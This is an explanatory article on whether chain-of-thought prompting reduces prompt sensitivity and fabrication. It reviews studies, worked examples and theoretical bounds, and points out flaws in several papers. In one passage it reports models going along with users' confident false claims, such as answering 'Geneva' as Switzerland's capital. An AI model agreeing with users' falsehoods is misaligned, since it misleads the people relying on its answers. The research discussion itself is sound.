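# Chain-of-thought prompting as a way to reduce prompt sensitivity and fabrication without retraining the model

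## What chain-of-thought prompting changes, and what prompt sensitivity means

Chain-of-thought prompting uses instructions or examples in the prompt to get a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. It is one form of structured prompting, which covers any prompt that prescribes a procedure, such as reasoning in steps, checking a draft, or declining to answer when unsure. These are all deployment-side interventions, meaning that whoever runs the system can make them without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training.

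An organisation might use a chain-of-thought prompt to make a model state fewer falsehoods, or to reduce prompt sensitivity, which is how much the model's results change when the prompt changes but the task does not. A prompt can achieve either without the other, so each needs its own measurement.

### One set of weights, many distributions

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a model that estimates a probability distribution over text. Given weights θ and a prompt x, the model assigns each possible response y a probability p(y | x, θ). It generates the response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already generated. Training sets θ. Changing the prompt from x to x′ after training changes the distribution to p(y | x′, θ) but leaves θ the same. A deployer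 who edits a prompt may well see fewer false answers, but the model has not learned anything, and undoing the edit restores the original distribution.

Reasoning steps act through the same dependence, since each step becomes part of the text that conditions everything after it. Kojima and colleagues made this explicit by running the model twice. They first gave it the question followed by "Let's think step by step" and collected the reasoning, z. Then they gave it the question, z and a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the answer from its output. The answer therefore came from p(answer | x, z, θ), whereas a direct prompt would have used p(answer | x, θ).

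Usually at least two parties write the prompt x. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for programmers, separates developer messages, written by the builder of an application, from user messages, written by the end user, and gives developer messages priority. Many people still call the developer's part the system prompt. OpenAI writes that part itself in its own products, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes a commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A bank that builds on someone else's model therefore controls the standing instructions but not how a customer phrases a question.

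A prompt-level fix needs no training data or access to the weights, but developers pay for the extra reasoning tokens. OpenAI warns that its `instructions` setting applies only to the current request, so an application that sends the instruction once loses it on the next request. A model update can also make a prompt stop working. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives an example from 2026, in which the line "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning first but, in the company's tests, did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort settings and above. That line asks for less reasoning, but nothing suggests that a line asking for more would be safer from updates. OpenAI recommends that developers pin an application to a dated version of a model and keep a set of tests for their prompts.

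### Worked examples and "Let's think step by step"

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which puts worked examples in front of each question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must work out how many it has now. The direct prompt first showed a similar problem about tennis balls with only its final answer, 11, and the model wrongly answered 27 for the apples. The step-by-step prompt also included the tennis-ball arithmetic (two cans of three balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11). With that prompt, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

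Wei and colleagues did not fine-tune the models. With eight worked examples in the prompt, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, went from 17.9% to 56.9% correct on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. They also tested whether the content of the reasoning steps mattered, using LaMDA, a smaller Google model. LaMDA scored 6.5% with examples that gave only the answer and 14.3% with examples that included reasoning. It scored 6.4% when rows of dots replaced the reasoning, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. So length alone did not help, and neither did reasoning that came too late to affect the answer. The gains appeared only in large models, and most models below 10 billion weights did worse with the steps.

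Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples from the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

These results are averages, and the same two papers also tested the effect of wording. Kojima and colleagues tried other trigger sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think" gave 57.5% accuracy, and "The answer is after the proof" gave 45.7%, 33 points below the best trigger. Wei and colleagues had three co-authors each write out the reasoning for the same examples in a coin-flipping task, and LaMDA's accuracy was 99.6%, 77.5% or 71.4% depending on the writer. All of these prompts beat the direct prompt, but accuracy still depended on how the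 chain-of-thought prompt was written.

By contrast, a less noticed comparison in Kojima and colleagues' results offers weak evidence that step-by-step prompting reduces prompt sensitivity. They ran each test with two versions of the cue that asks for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, changing the cue moved accuracy from 12.7% to 54.3% with the direct prompt, but only from 54.8% to 52.3% with the step-by-step prompt. The evidence is weak because two cues are very few, and because much of the direct prompt's swing probably came from replies that the scoring program could not read as yes or no. Random guessing would score about 50% on these questions, far above 12.7%.

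### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

Models in 2022 reasoned in writing mostly when prompted to. Reasoning models do so at length before answering, without being asked, because their developers trained them to. In *Reasoning best practices*, written for its o-series reasoning models, OpenAI tells developers that prompting these models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder performance. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises against specifying a step-by-step process unless the exact path matters. Anthropic lists reasoning as always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and trying to disable it in a request to Fable 5.2 returns an error.

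Models often reason without being asked to, which complicates any measurement of what the prompt adds. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared chain-of-thought prompting with two kinds of direct answer. They either asked for the final answer alone or forced one by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the model off after at most 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Even when told never to show working, 29 models with downloadable weights replied at length about a third of the time. Length somewhat overstates reasoning, since 63% of the long replies to a milder request on GSM8K contained a reasoning step. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model running with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting when compared with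 asking for a direct answer, and 16.0 when compared with forcing one. The smaller gain is the relevant one for a deployer who would otherwise just ask, and it is small because the model was mostly reasoning already.

Ariel and colleagues also found one way that wording changes results. Rewording only the sentence that asks for the final answer changed how often a model reasoned, and in every model where that frequency changed substantially, accuracy was higher when the model reasoned more often. Accuracy on forced answers hardly changed. At least some prompt sensitivity on mathematics therefore comes from whether the model reasons at all, and a prompt that reliably triggers reasoning should remove that part. A model that always reasons may have little of this sensitivity to remove.

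### Fabrication and three of its causes

Fabrication, which most papers call hallucination, is false or unsupported content stated as fact. The fabrication rate is the share of all responses, including abstentions, that contain a fabrication. A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. If a model receives 100 questions, abstains on 40 and answers 12 of the rest falsely, its fabrication rate is 12%, but a study that counts only attempted answers would report 20%.

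A wrong sum stated with confidence and an invented court case are both fabrications under this definition. They can have different causes, and the LaMDA mistakes that Wei and colleagues collected illustrate three causes that require different remedies.

- **Missing knowledge.** Asked whether it is plausible that Nazem Kadri "was out at home", the model wrote that Kadri is a hockey player, which is true, and that being out at home is part of hockey, which is false (it belongs to baseball). It concluded that the sentence was plausible. The conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise is untrue.
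- **A misread question.** Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver. The model subtracted 30 from 110, called the result the silver coins and gave her 30 gold ones. She has 70.
- **A faulty inference.** Dan plants 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns on each rose. The model set up 3 × 25 × 8 correctly and wrote 300, where the product is 600.

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers to GSM8K questions and sorted them by what it would take to repair the reasoning. In 8% only a calculation was wrong, in 16% the model had put a wrong number into an otherwise sound argument, and in 22% it had left out one step. The other 54% needed substantial rewriting, and almost all of those involved some misunderstanding of the question. There is no separate category for missing knowledge, since school mathematics problems supply the facts needed to solve them. Factual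 questions require the model to supply those facts itself. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, a survey of the early research by Yu, He and colleagues (2023), concludes that results on such open-domain questions depend heavily on the quality of the model's own knowledge, and that chain-of-thought prompting may even make performance worse if used improperly. The large gains on arithmetic are therefore weak evidence about whether the method reduces fabrication in general.

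### Five wordings of one prompt

To measure prompt sensitivity, a tester needs several versions of the same prompt. The tester can create them with meaning-preserving changes, which alter wording, spelling or layout but not the correct answer. These changes can be made to the question or to the prompt template, the fixed instructions around each question. Most published scores involve no such variation. They come from model-level evaluations, in which the evaluator reports the result as a property of the model, usually after testing it with one fixed prompt and setup.

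In an invented example, a tester writes five wordings of a direct prompt and five of each of two structured prompts, and measures the fabrication rate for each wording. If r₁ to r₅ are the five rates for one prompt and r̄ is their mean, the mean absolute deviation is (|r₁ − r̄| + … + |r₅ − r̄|) / 5. For the direct prompt, this is (10 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 10) / 5 = 6 percentage points.

| Prompt | Fabrication rate under each wording (%) | Mean (%) | Mean absolute deviation (points) |
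|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 30 | 6 |
| Structured prompt A | 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 | 25 | 6 |
| Structured prompt B | 29, 30, 30, 30, 31 | 30 | 0.4 |

Prompt A lowers the average fabrication rate by 5 points but doesn't reduce prompt sensitivity, because every wording improves by the same amount and the gap between the best and worst wordings is still 20 points. Prompt B nearly eliminates that gap but leaves the average fabrication rate unchanged. Reporting that prompt B "makes the model more reliable" would be true of its consistency across wordings but badly misleading about how often it fabricates.

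Which prompt is better depends on whether the deployer cares more about the average or the worst case. A is better on average over the five wordings, but the worst wording gives 35% under A and 31% under B. A deployer who has to guarantee a ceiling and cannot control how users write might reasonably choose B, despite its higher mean.

The rate of false answers can also stay the same across wordings while individual answers change. Two wordings might each produce 30 false answers to the same 100 questions, all on different questions, so that 60 answers change between true and false. To detect this, the tester has to compare the answers question by question or use something like the formal Prompt Sensitivity score.

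### Variation between repeated runs

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Most systems choose each token at random from the model's distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how readily they choose less likely tokens. Under greedy decoding, the system always takes the most likely token. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding, so their results without examples were deterministic, and random sampling did not cause the 33-point gap between their trigger sentences. The ± figures that Wei and colleagues report for LaMDA come from five random seeds, but each seed shuffled the order of the worked examples, so the figures reflect changes to the prompt rather than repeated runs of the same prompt.

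Deployers often cannot turn off the randomness in current commercial models. OpenAI describes its models' output as non-deterministic, and Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting for Fable 5.2. Even with greedy decoding, Ariel and colleagues found that one provider's service did not repeat its outputs exactly. The effect of randomness depends on what is being measured. When Ariel and colleagues sampled five models at temperature 0.7 instead of using greedy decoding, the measured gains from chain-of-thought prompting changed by less than a point.

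The effect can be much larger for a fabrication rate on a modest test set. Suppose a model fabricates with probability 30% on each of 200 questions, independently. The rate from one run of one prompt then has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 points. Five wordings with no real difference between them, run once each, would typically show a mean absolute deviation of about 2.3 points. The rates in the table therefore have to be read as averages over many runs. To establish prompt B's 0.4, a tester would have to repeat every wording many times and subtract the variation that appears when the wording stays the same.

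## Theory: why reasoning steps might dampen the effect of wording, and what they cannot supply

When a model reasons before it answers, the wording of a question can affect the answer in two ways. It can change the reasoning z that the model writes, and it can affect the answer directly, because the question x is still in the prompt when the model produces p(answer | x, z, θ). Suppose two people ask the question about the cafeteria's apples in different words, and the model writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 for both. The text that matters most for the answer is then the same, so the difference in wording should have little effect. But if one wording changes the reasoning, later steps may carry the difference forward and even enlarge it.

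### Reasoning as a repeated step

In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model reasoning as repeatedly applying one function, f. The question is a vector x, and the model's internal state after step k is a vector hₖ. The first state is h₁ = f(0, x) and each later one is hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x), so every later step uses both the previous state and the question. Rewording the question changes x to x + δ.

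Their main assumption is that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in its inputs can change its output only by a limited multiple:

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

The constant γ limits how much of any difference in the previous state carries over to the next, and C limits how much the reworded question adds at each step. Wang and colleagues assume that γ is below 1. If γ is 0.5, each step at least halves the existing difference, but the question is also an input to every step, so its new wording can add to the difference each time.

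Their Theorem 1 adds up these contributions. After K steps, the change in the state is at most B(K) times the change in the question, where

B(K) = Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)

and A is the largest possible ratio of the change in the first state, h₁, to the change in the question. As K grows, γᴷ goes to zero and B(K) approaches C/(1 − γ), which is above zero. If the final state can move by a distance R before the answer changes, the guarantee for very long reasoning covers only rewordings smaller than R(1 − γ)/C.

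### Does the bound fall with more steps?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the bound falls as K increases, and therefore that longer reasoning reduces the effect of wording. Rearranging the formula shows when it falls:

B(K) = C/(1 − γ) + (A − C/(1 − γ))γᴷ

The second term shrinks towards zero with every step. If A is greater than C/(1 − γ), that term is positive and the bound falls towards its limit. If A is smaller, the term is negative and the bound rises towards the limit. With γ = 0.5 and C = 1, the threshold is A = 2.

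| Steps (K) | Bound if A = 4 | Bound if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.875 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 |

The paper's definitions rule out the falling column. Since h₁ = f(0, x), both wordings start from the same zero state, and the Lipschitz condition limits the change in h₁ to C times the change in the question. A is therefore at most C, which is less than C/(1 − γ) whenever γ is between 0 and 1, so the bound rises with K. The A = 4 column also contradicts itself, because A = 4 means the state can change by up to 4 times the change in the question after one step, while the formula allows only 3 times.

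The problem comes from one line of the proof in the paper's Appendix C. Wang and colleagues correctly derive a bound that contains γᴷ times the change in the state *before* the first step. In the next line, they replace that change with the change *after* the first step but leave the exponent unchanged. If the starting state is zero, the original term vanishes and the correct bound becomes C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ), which can only rise as K increases.

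One can reasonably repair the argument by noting that a real model has already processed the whole prompt when it begins its first step, so its starting state does depend on the wording. The paper's Theorem 2, which applies the argument to a simplified attention mechanism, defines A from this earlier state. A can then be large, and the bound falls if the initial processing of the prompt magnifies a rewording by more than C/(1 − γ). Whether real models meet that condition has to be measured, and the published estimates cover only γ.

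Those estimates are weak. Wang and colleagues obtained them by assuming that the bound holds as an equality and fitting γ to the observed changes. All the values were below 1, but they ranged from 0.014 to 0.896. The theorem treats γ as fixed for a given model, yet the values for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.014 on one dataset to 0.476 on another.

### Measured fluctuation

Wang and colleagues also measured how much answers varied between prompts. For each combination of model and dataset, they collected between 11 and 29 prompts from three automatic methods for improving prompts, and ran each prompt once at temperature 0. For each question they calculated the normalised entropy of the answers, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ M, where M is the number of prompts and pᵢ is the share that led to answer i. This "output fluctuation" is 0 if all prompts lead to the same answer and 1 if each leads to a different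 one. If 16 prompts split evenly between two answers, the value is 0.25.

The four main models were small and had downloadable weights. Llama-R1 8B is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Qwen3 8B ran in its reasoning mode. MATH contains competition problems, while MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. Each cell gives average accuracy, then fluctuation.

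| Model | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2%, 0.475 | 11.2%, 0.622 | 17.5%, 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8%, 0.366 | 41.0%, 0.350 | 26.6%, 0.467 |
| Llama-R1 8B | 64.8%, 0.158 | 44.8%, 0.292 | 28.5%, 0.371 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.2%, 0.097 | 46.9%, 0.162 | 37.3%, 0.214 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama-R1 8B make the most informative comparison because they share an architecture but differ in training. Llama-R1 8B, which was trained to reason, fluctuated less on all three datasets, even when all the models received the same prompts. This is evidence about trained reasoning, so a deployer who only edits the prompt can't assume the same gain.

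Low fluctuation also did not mean that the answers were right. Qwen3 8B was far steadier than Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, yet it got more than 60% of the questions wrong. Different measures of prompt sensitivity can also move in opposite directions. On MATH, fluctuation fell from 0.366 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.284 for the 70B version, but the spread in accuracy between prompts grew from ±7.2 to ±12.8 points. Fluctuation measures disagreement on each question, whereas a few prompts that do badly across the whole test can widen the spread in accuracy.

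Wang and colleagues first sorted responses by how many steps they contained. Fluctuation generally fell as the count rose towards eight. One-step responses also fluctuated little, which the researchers attribute to easy questions. They then told the models to reason in exactly K steps, for K from 1 to 16. The models did not follow this instruction strictly, so the researchers again plotted fluctuation against the number of steps actually written. Fluctuation fell as the number of steps rose, then levelled off.

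That pattern fits the idea that reasoning dampens the effect of wording up to a point, but the design can't isolate the cause. The experiment didn't fix the number of reasoning steps, which depends on the question and the model. The main curves pool all the models, so some of the decline could come from steadier models writing longer answers. The experiment also compares longer with shorter reasoning, whereas a deployer would want to compare a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct one.

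### Why the bound does not settle what models do

The actual change can lie anywhere below an upper bound, so measured fluctuation can fall with K even if the bound rises. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues' claim that some effect of wording always survives does not follow from the nonzero limit, which shows only that the bound never reaches zero. A model that wrote exactly the same answer under both wordings would still satisfy the theorem.

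Written reasoning also differs from the model in the theorem because it passes through words between steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an experiment that added random noise to a model's internal states. When the model reasoned in words, accuracy stayed flat under small amounts of noise and dropped sharply beyond a threshold. When it passed vectors from step to step without turning them into words, accuracy declined from the smallest amounts of noise onwards. Choosing a word works like rounding. A small disturbance leaves the choice unchanged and disappears, while a slightly larger one changes the word and everything that follows. Such a jump breaks the Lipschitz condition or makes its constants so large that the bound is useless.

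The theorem also fits poorly with evidence about the timing of disturbances. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that reasoning models usually recovered when someone altered their reasoning partway through, but recovered less well from early alterations. If every step shrank the differences it inherited, the effect of an early alteration would have the most steps in which to fade. One possible reason for the mismatch is that later steps can draw on all the earlier text, whereas in Wang and colleagues' model f receives only the latest state and the question. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* proves, for a simplified setting, that a model corrects errors better when it uses the earlier steps together than when it treats each step in isolation.

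### Why prompts with the same meaning give different outputs

The size of the original disturbance matters as well, and Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied how it arises inside the model before any reasoning begins. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector called a hidden state. Liu and Chu took two prompts with the same meaning and asked how far apart the log probabilities of the next token could be. Treating the rest of the network as approximately linear, they obtained

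|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖

where Δh is the difference between the two hidden states at a given layer and the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to that state. Two prompts are certain to give similar outputs only if this product is small.

Liu and Chu tested 11 models, none larger than 4 billion weights, with 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient fell, but not enough to stop the product of the two from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose early stages moved pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning when they should cluster them.

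That contrast may partly reflect a difference in how the distances were measured. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances. Two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the figure of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Distances between unscaled vectors grow as the vectors get longer, which commonly happens in deeper layers, even if the angle between them stays the same.

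They also overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's and let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap in log probability was 2.49 without overwriting, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting the state a quarter of the way through the layers cut the gap to 1.66, halfway cut it to 1.06, and three quarters of the way cut it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This is better evidence that the dispersal matters, though some of the trend would appear regardless, because copying a state just before the output nearly copies the output too.

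Among small changes to a prompt, typing errors generally changed the hidden states most, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, and then paraphrases. Typing errors break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase that replaces a few words leaves most tokens unchanged. In all but the two smallest models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. However, several of the 12 templates ended without asking for a letter or supplying the cue "Answer:", so a model may reasonably begin its response with a word other than A, B, C or D. This would count as sensitivity even if the model went on to choose the same option.

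Liu and Chu examined only the first token after the prompt, which limits what their results imply for chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons first and gives its answer many tokens later. Their work helps explain why the model's responses to the two wordings differ at the start, but it doesn't show whether reasoning then makes them converge.

### A floor under fabrication

Even if reasoning removed every effect of wording, the model could still give the same false answer each time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why some false answers should be expected from a base model, which has been trained to predict a large body of text but not yet trained further to be an assistant. Its argument extends that of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) to cover prompts and abstentions.

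Kalai and colleagues treat generation as a classification problem. Any language model can classify responses as valid or invalid if we accept those it assigns a probability above some threshold and reject the rest. For a test set that is half valid responses and half random errors, they prove that the rate at which a base model generates errors is at least about twice its misclassification rate. A base model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones must therefore generate some false ones.

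The analysis then turns to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It treats the correct answer to each question as a random pick from the possible answers, independent of every other fact. The key step of the proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*. If the answer to a question never appeared in training, the trained model is independent of that answer, as if the answer were drawn after training had finished. No classifier can beat chance on such a question, so the misclassification rate on these questions averages one half. They therefore add half their total probability to the overall misclassification rate, and doubling that contribution gives an error rate about equal to the probability of meeting such a question.

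To estimate that probability from the training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method due to Alan Turing. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If sr is the share of training examples whose question received an answer exactly once, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ (unrelated to the δ in Wang and colleagues' model) measures miscalibration. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The correction terms matter unless N is very large. With 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million training examples and about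 8% for a million.

The facts seen once are used only to estimate how many others the model never saw, so the result does not imply that models get the seen-once facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses only on the rest. Its error rate is close to sr, so the floor is nearly exact in this setting.

This idealised setting assumes that the training data contain no errors, each fact has only one phrasing, and users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where these conditions fail. The setting also assumes that facts are independent, but a failure of that assumption would tend to lower error rates, since a model can partly infer many real facts from others. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one form of the 2023 bound becomes vacuous once the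 training corpus is large enough relative to the set of unseen facts.

### How abstaining escapes the floor

"I don't know" is a valid response under the theorem, so its error rate has the same denominator as the fabrication rate. A model that always abstains has an error rate of zero. This is possible because the floor falls as δ rises, where δ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training data give to the responses the model favours. If the training data answer 90% of such questions and abstain on 10%, this model has δ = 0.9, and the floor disappears.

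Base models rarely escape the floor this way because pretraining rewards them for matching the training data, which keeps δ small. Later training can break that match, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that does not fabricate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore does not imply that a deployed assistant must fabricate. A prompt that asks the model to abstain, perhaps with a stated confidence target, acts on δ, the one term that can remove the floor.

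### What reasoning can add

A chain-of-thought prompt that never leads the model to abstain has no such effect. The model produces its reasoning from the prompt, its weights and random sampling. If none of these contains information about a particular person's birthday, the reasoning can't either, and a guess is still right about once in 365 times. This part of the argument doesn't depend on any assumption about calibration, so it applies to reasoning models as much as to base models. Adding the fact to the prompt, for example through a search, changes the odds.

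Reasoning can help when the information is already in a model's weights but a direct answer fails to use it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered directly and gave 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. A model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so answering directly requires it to count letters that are not separate in its input. Spelling the word out puts each letter into the text. The two models also differ in training, so the example shows that reasoning can help, but not that a prompt would be enough.

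Reasoning can also combine facts. Suppose a model never saw Anna's birthday but learned that she is Ben's twin and that Ben was born on 3 May. Writing down both facts may let it infer the date. This is consistent with the theorem, because Anna's birthday is not independent of what the model learned. The inference can be wrong if one of the stored facts is wrong. The theory also gives no estimate of how often the facts people ask about can be inferred this way.

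A model's answers can also vary because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times with the same prompt, which told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

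## An experiment that divides fabrication between prompt and model

A deployer whose model states falsehoods can rewrite the prompt or switch to another model, and the better choice depends on whether the prompt or the model causes the falsehoods. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tried to separate the two causes by running several models under several types of prompt. They attributed fabrication to the prompts if a model's fabrication rate changed a lot between prompts, and to the models if the rate changed a lot between models. Their main result is that models fabricated in 38.3% of responses to vague prompts and 18.1% of responses to chain-of-thought prompts.

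### Five models and five types of prompt

The experiment tested LLaMA 2 13B, Mistral 7B Instruct, DeepSeek 67B, OpenChat-3.5 and a community model that the paper calls Gwen. All are open, and most date from 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Each model received 100 examples from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, QAFactEval checks whether a text agrees with its source, and HallucinationEval covers several domains and labels different kinds of fabrication. The team used three random seeds at temperature 0.7. If the team ran every combination, it collected 5 × 5 × 300 × 3 = 22,500 responses.

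They illustrate the five prompt types with one question about Switzerland.

| Prompt type | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "Answer the following question: What is the capital of Switzerland?" |
| Few-shot | The same question after solved examples for Germany and Italy |
| Instruction | Tells the model to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely and correctly |
| Chain-of-thought | "Think step-by-step", then steps that end with "The capital is Bern" |
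| Vague or misleading | Asks about "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva" |

Their "hallucination rate" is the percentage of responses with a factual or logical error, so it has the same denominator as the fabrication rate. They scored responses with QAFactEval's software and some manual review. The software compares a text with a source, but they do not explain how they applied it to TruthfulQA, whose questions come without a source. They also had experts rate 100 responses for severity but report no figure for agreement between the experts.

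### How much of the 20-point gap belongs to chain-of-thought

The gap between 38.3% and 18.1% compares the worst prompt type with the best, and few deployers start from a prompt that suggests a false answer. A plain question or instruction is a fairer baseline. The five models' overall rates, which average 27.1%, give a rough estimate of it. If every prompt type had equal weight, the rates for the five types must add up to about 135.4. Subtracting 38.3 and 18.1 leaves 79.0 for the zero-shot, few-shot and instruction prompts, an average of 26.3% each. Chain-of-thought prompting is about 8 points below that average, rather than the 20 points between the best and worst types. Its advantage over the instruction prompt alone may be smaller still, since Anh-Hoang and colleagues report that instruction prompts also reduced fabrication in every model.

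Eight points would still matter, since that is about the gap between LLaMA 2, which had the highest overall rate (31.3%), and DeepSeek, which had the lowest (23.2%). On these figures, a deployer of an average model could gain about as much from a better prompt as a LLaMA 2 user could from switching to DeepSeek.

But the sample prompts make it unclear what the experiment measured. The chain-of-thought sample contains the correct answer, Bern. It may be meant to show a prompt followed by the expected response, but it doesn't mark where the prompt ends, whereas the few-shot sample labels the place for the model's output. If the real prompts also contained the answers, a model could score well by copying them, and the 18.1% would be weak evidence about reasoning.

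The vague sample has the opposite flaw, because a model that replies "Geneva" may be agreeing with the user even though it could have given the right answer. The news site The Decoder reported that this tendency varies between models in its coverage of Phare, a benchmark that includes tests of how models respond to confident false claims. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max and Gemma 3 27B were especially likely to go along with such claims, while Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick were much less likely to. A high fabrication rate under the vague prompts may therefore have little to do with vagueness.

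Anh-Hoang and colleagues tried to define vagueness objectively. Their Prompt Clarity Score gives one point each for specifying a role, a task and output format, units, a time or version, a policy on sources, and what to do when unsure. A prompt that scores 2 or less is vague, and one that scores 5 or 6 is specific. By a fair count, none of the five sample prompts scores above 2, including the chain-of-thought sample, so the score does not separate the prompt types. The paper's example of a specific factual prompt, which is not one of the five types, asks for the capital of Switzerland in a fixed format and tells the model to output "UNKNOWN" if unsure. Permission to abstain can reduce fabrication regardless of how clear the rest of the prompt is.

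*Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates* (2024), an earlier comparison of prompting strategies, found that the best technique depended on the type of problem and that simpler techniques often reduced fabrication more than complex ones. This is another reason not to generalise from the 18.1%.

### Results that contradict each other

The paper is inconsistent about whether prompt type matters. The caption to a later figure says that "prompt family only weakly perturbs" the fabrication rate, and the accompanying text says the prompt variants were semantically equivalent. But the rate more than doubles between chain-of-thought and vague prompts, and a vague prompt names the wrong city.

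The reported spreads also conflict. The paper reports that LLaMA 2's rates under the five prompts differed from their mean by 9.1 points on average, but it gives the model's overall rate a standard deviation of only 5 points across the same prompts and seeds. A standard deviation can't be smaller than the mean absolute deviation of the same numbers. The figures for DeepSeek, OpenChat and Gwen have the same problem.

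Two tables give different average rates for the same models. LLaMA 2 fabricates in 27.8% of responses on TruthfulQA and 34.6% on HallucinationEval in one table, but in 31.2% and 27.6% in the other, so the dataset with the higher rate differs between the tables. The second table also lists rates between 4.7% and 14.3% for GPT-4, but the team writes in the limitations section that it did not evaluate GPT-4, so those rates can't be used as evidence. HallucinationEval is also hard to identify. A benchmark with a similar name, *HaluEval* (2023), mainly tests whether models can recognise fabrications in text, which is a different skill from avoiding them.

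The published text also still contains notes to the authors, including a comment that after a suggested change "a reviewer will clearly see how your paper goes beyond" earlier surveys. The notes don't make the measurements wrong, but together with the conflicting tables they suggest that nobody checked the final version closely. The direction of the main result is plausible and agrees with the 2022 gains on arithmetic, but deployers should not base decisions on the size of the effect.

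### When the model lacks the fact

Anh-Hoang and colleagues also report that chain-of-thought prompting can backfire when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question. Asking for steps sometimes produced a longer answer that was still false, and the answer could include detailed reasoning that justified the falsehood. They observed this but did not measure it, and they give no count or example of such cases. The observation fits the theoretical argument that reasoning cannot supply a fact absent from both the prompt and the weights. It also points to a risk that the theory leaves out, which is that a detailed false answer may be more convincing than a short one.

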